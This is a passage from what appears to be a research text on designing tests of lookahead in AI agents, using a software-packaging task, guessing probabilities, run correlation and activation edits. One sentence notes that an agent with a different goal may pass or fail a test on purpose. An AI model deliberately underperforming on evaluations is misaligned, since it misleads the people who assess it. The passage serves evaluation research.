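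The Animal-AI environment already provides much of what such a comparison needs for detours and other spatial tasks. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes ready-made agents and thousands of tasks, modelled on animal experiments, that a designer can vary automatically.

### A study of a software agent

Suppose an agent has to package a program and install it on a machine, saving time where it can. At step 4, it chooses one of four packing modes and cannot change the mode later. All four produce a working package, but one randomly selected mode finishes a minute sooner. Steps 5 to 11 are routine work, such as updating the documentation. At step 12, the agent runs the installer, which can open only one of the four modes on that machine. A wrong choice therefore causes no trouble until eight steps later.

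The agent can work out the correct mode from three files it reads in steps 1 to 3. The order identifies the machine, a register lists how each machine stores data, and the installer's manual lists which mode suits each kind of storage. No file gives the correct mode for the order. For each variant, the designer invents new names and a new rule, and picks the correct mode at random, regardless of which mode is fastest.

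Each variant has three versions. In the delayed version, the installation comes at step 12. In the immediate version, it comes at step 5, before the routine work. In the repacking version, the agent also reads in the order that the machine will repack the program itself, so every mode will work and the agent should choose the fastest. The following table gives the average number of correct choices that each way of choosing should produce in 40 variants. Its values, like those in the previous table, follow from definitions.

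| Way of choosing | Delayed version | Immediate version | Repacking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the fastest mode | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Uses cached values or a successor representation, with no experience of the new modes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always matches the mode to the machine | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Planner, depth 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Planner, depth 3 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Planner, depth 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

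An agent that habitually matches modes to machines performs perfectly in the delayed version without considering the installation. The repacking version exposes this habit because the match no longer matters. The immediate version is useful for agents like the depth-3 planner, which interprets the files and applies the rule correctly but can't simulate far enough ahead to reach the installation in the delayed version.

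The designer should write down the scoring rule before the first run. The score depends only on the first mode the agent commits to, even if the agent later notices a mistake. A missing or invalid choice counts as wrong, and the designer repeats a run only if a technical fault stops it before step 4. To pass, the agent must choose correctly in at least 18 of 40 delayed variants and at least 18 of 40 repacking variants. Failing the delayed version counts as evidence of limited lookahead only if the agent chose correctly in at least 36 of 40 immediate variants. Testing whether success also depends on lookahead would require the early and late letters from the exhibition example.

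### How many first attempts are enough

An agent that guesses has a one-in-four chance of choosing the correct mode. The probability that it gets at least k of n variants right is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, x) · 0.25^x · 0.75^(n − x),

where the sum runs from x = k to n, and C(n, x) is the number of ways to pick x variants out of n. For 40 variants, this gives the following:

| Correct choices required | Chance that a guessing agent reaches this score |
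|---|---|
| 15 | 5.4% |
| 16 | 2.6% |
| 17 | 1.2% |
| 18 | 0.5% |

The probability of passing by guessing has to include every score at or above the threshold. Boeckle and colleagues required five correct choices in ten trials, with a one-in-five chance of guessing each correctly. They gave the probability as 0.026, which is the probability of exactly five correct choices. The probability of five or more is 0.033, which is still below their limit of 0.05.

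A guessing agent will rarely reach a threshold of 18, but an agent that looks ahead only occasionally may also fall short. An agent that chooses correctly 60% of the time will reach 18 in about 98% of studies, while one that chooses correctly 40% of the time will reach it in only 31%. With 160 variants and a threshold of 54, the 40% agent would pass about 95% of the time, and a guessing agent would still pass less than 1% of the time.

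First attempts are easier to get from language models than from animals, because a designer can restart a model with no record of earlier runs, while a crow can meet a problem for the first time only once. The designer has to clear any memory that the scaffold keeps and must not give the agent feedback on its performance between variants. Keeping the scored variants private and generating new ones for each new model reduces the risk that the model has been trained on them.

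Restarting also lets the designer sample the same choice several times, which matters because one run can be misleading. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that on a 15-task slice of τ-bench, changing only the scaffold moved one model's average by 0.267 (four tasks), but the noise from using a single trial was 0.133 (two tasks).

However, five runs of one variant are not worth as much as five variants, because a model that misreads a file once will often misread it again. If each of N runs belongs to a group of m runs on the same variant, and two runs in a group have a correlation of ρ, the data are worth about

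N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 40 variants, five runs of each and a correlation of 0.6, the 200 runs are worth about 59. The pass rule should therefore use one run per variant, chosen in advance. The others can show whether an agent that chooses correctly half the time is inconsistent on every variant or always succeeds on some and always fails on others. In the second case, the designer can look for a cue or a difficulty that those variants share.

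### Testing behaviour and looking inside

An agent could pass every version of the test by looking up its choices in a large enough table. A behavioral test with a limited number of choices can therefore rule out particular reactive agents, but it can't separate every agent that looks ahead from every agent that doesn't, as the formal definition of B requires.

Cherep and colleagues see internal analysis as a complement to behavioral tests. A test can find a pattern, and researchers can then examine how the model produces it. They caution that findings about a model's internals are hard to turn into descriptions that hold across environments. Arghal and colleagues put more weight on internal analysis and argue that behavioral evaluation alone isn't enough to attribute goals to an agent. An agent may fail because it lacks an ability rather than because it isn't pursuing the goal, and an agent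 with a different goal may pass or fail on purpose.

In the packaging study, researchers could try to decode from the model's activations at step 4 whether each mode will work at step 12. They could then edit that information, as researchers did with plans in Sokoban, and see whether the model chooses another mode. If the choice changes to match the edited outcome, that would be evidence against a stored answer. If the choice stays the same, the model may still be looking ahead, because the edit may have missed the place where the model uses the information.

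Such edits require access to a model's activations, which outside researchers usually have only for open models. For most commercial models, the developer would have to run this part of the study or give the testers access.
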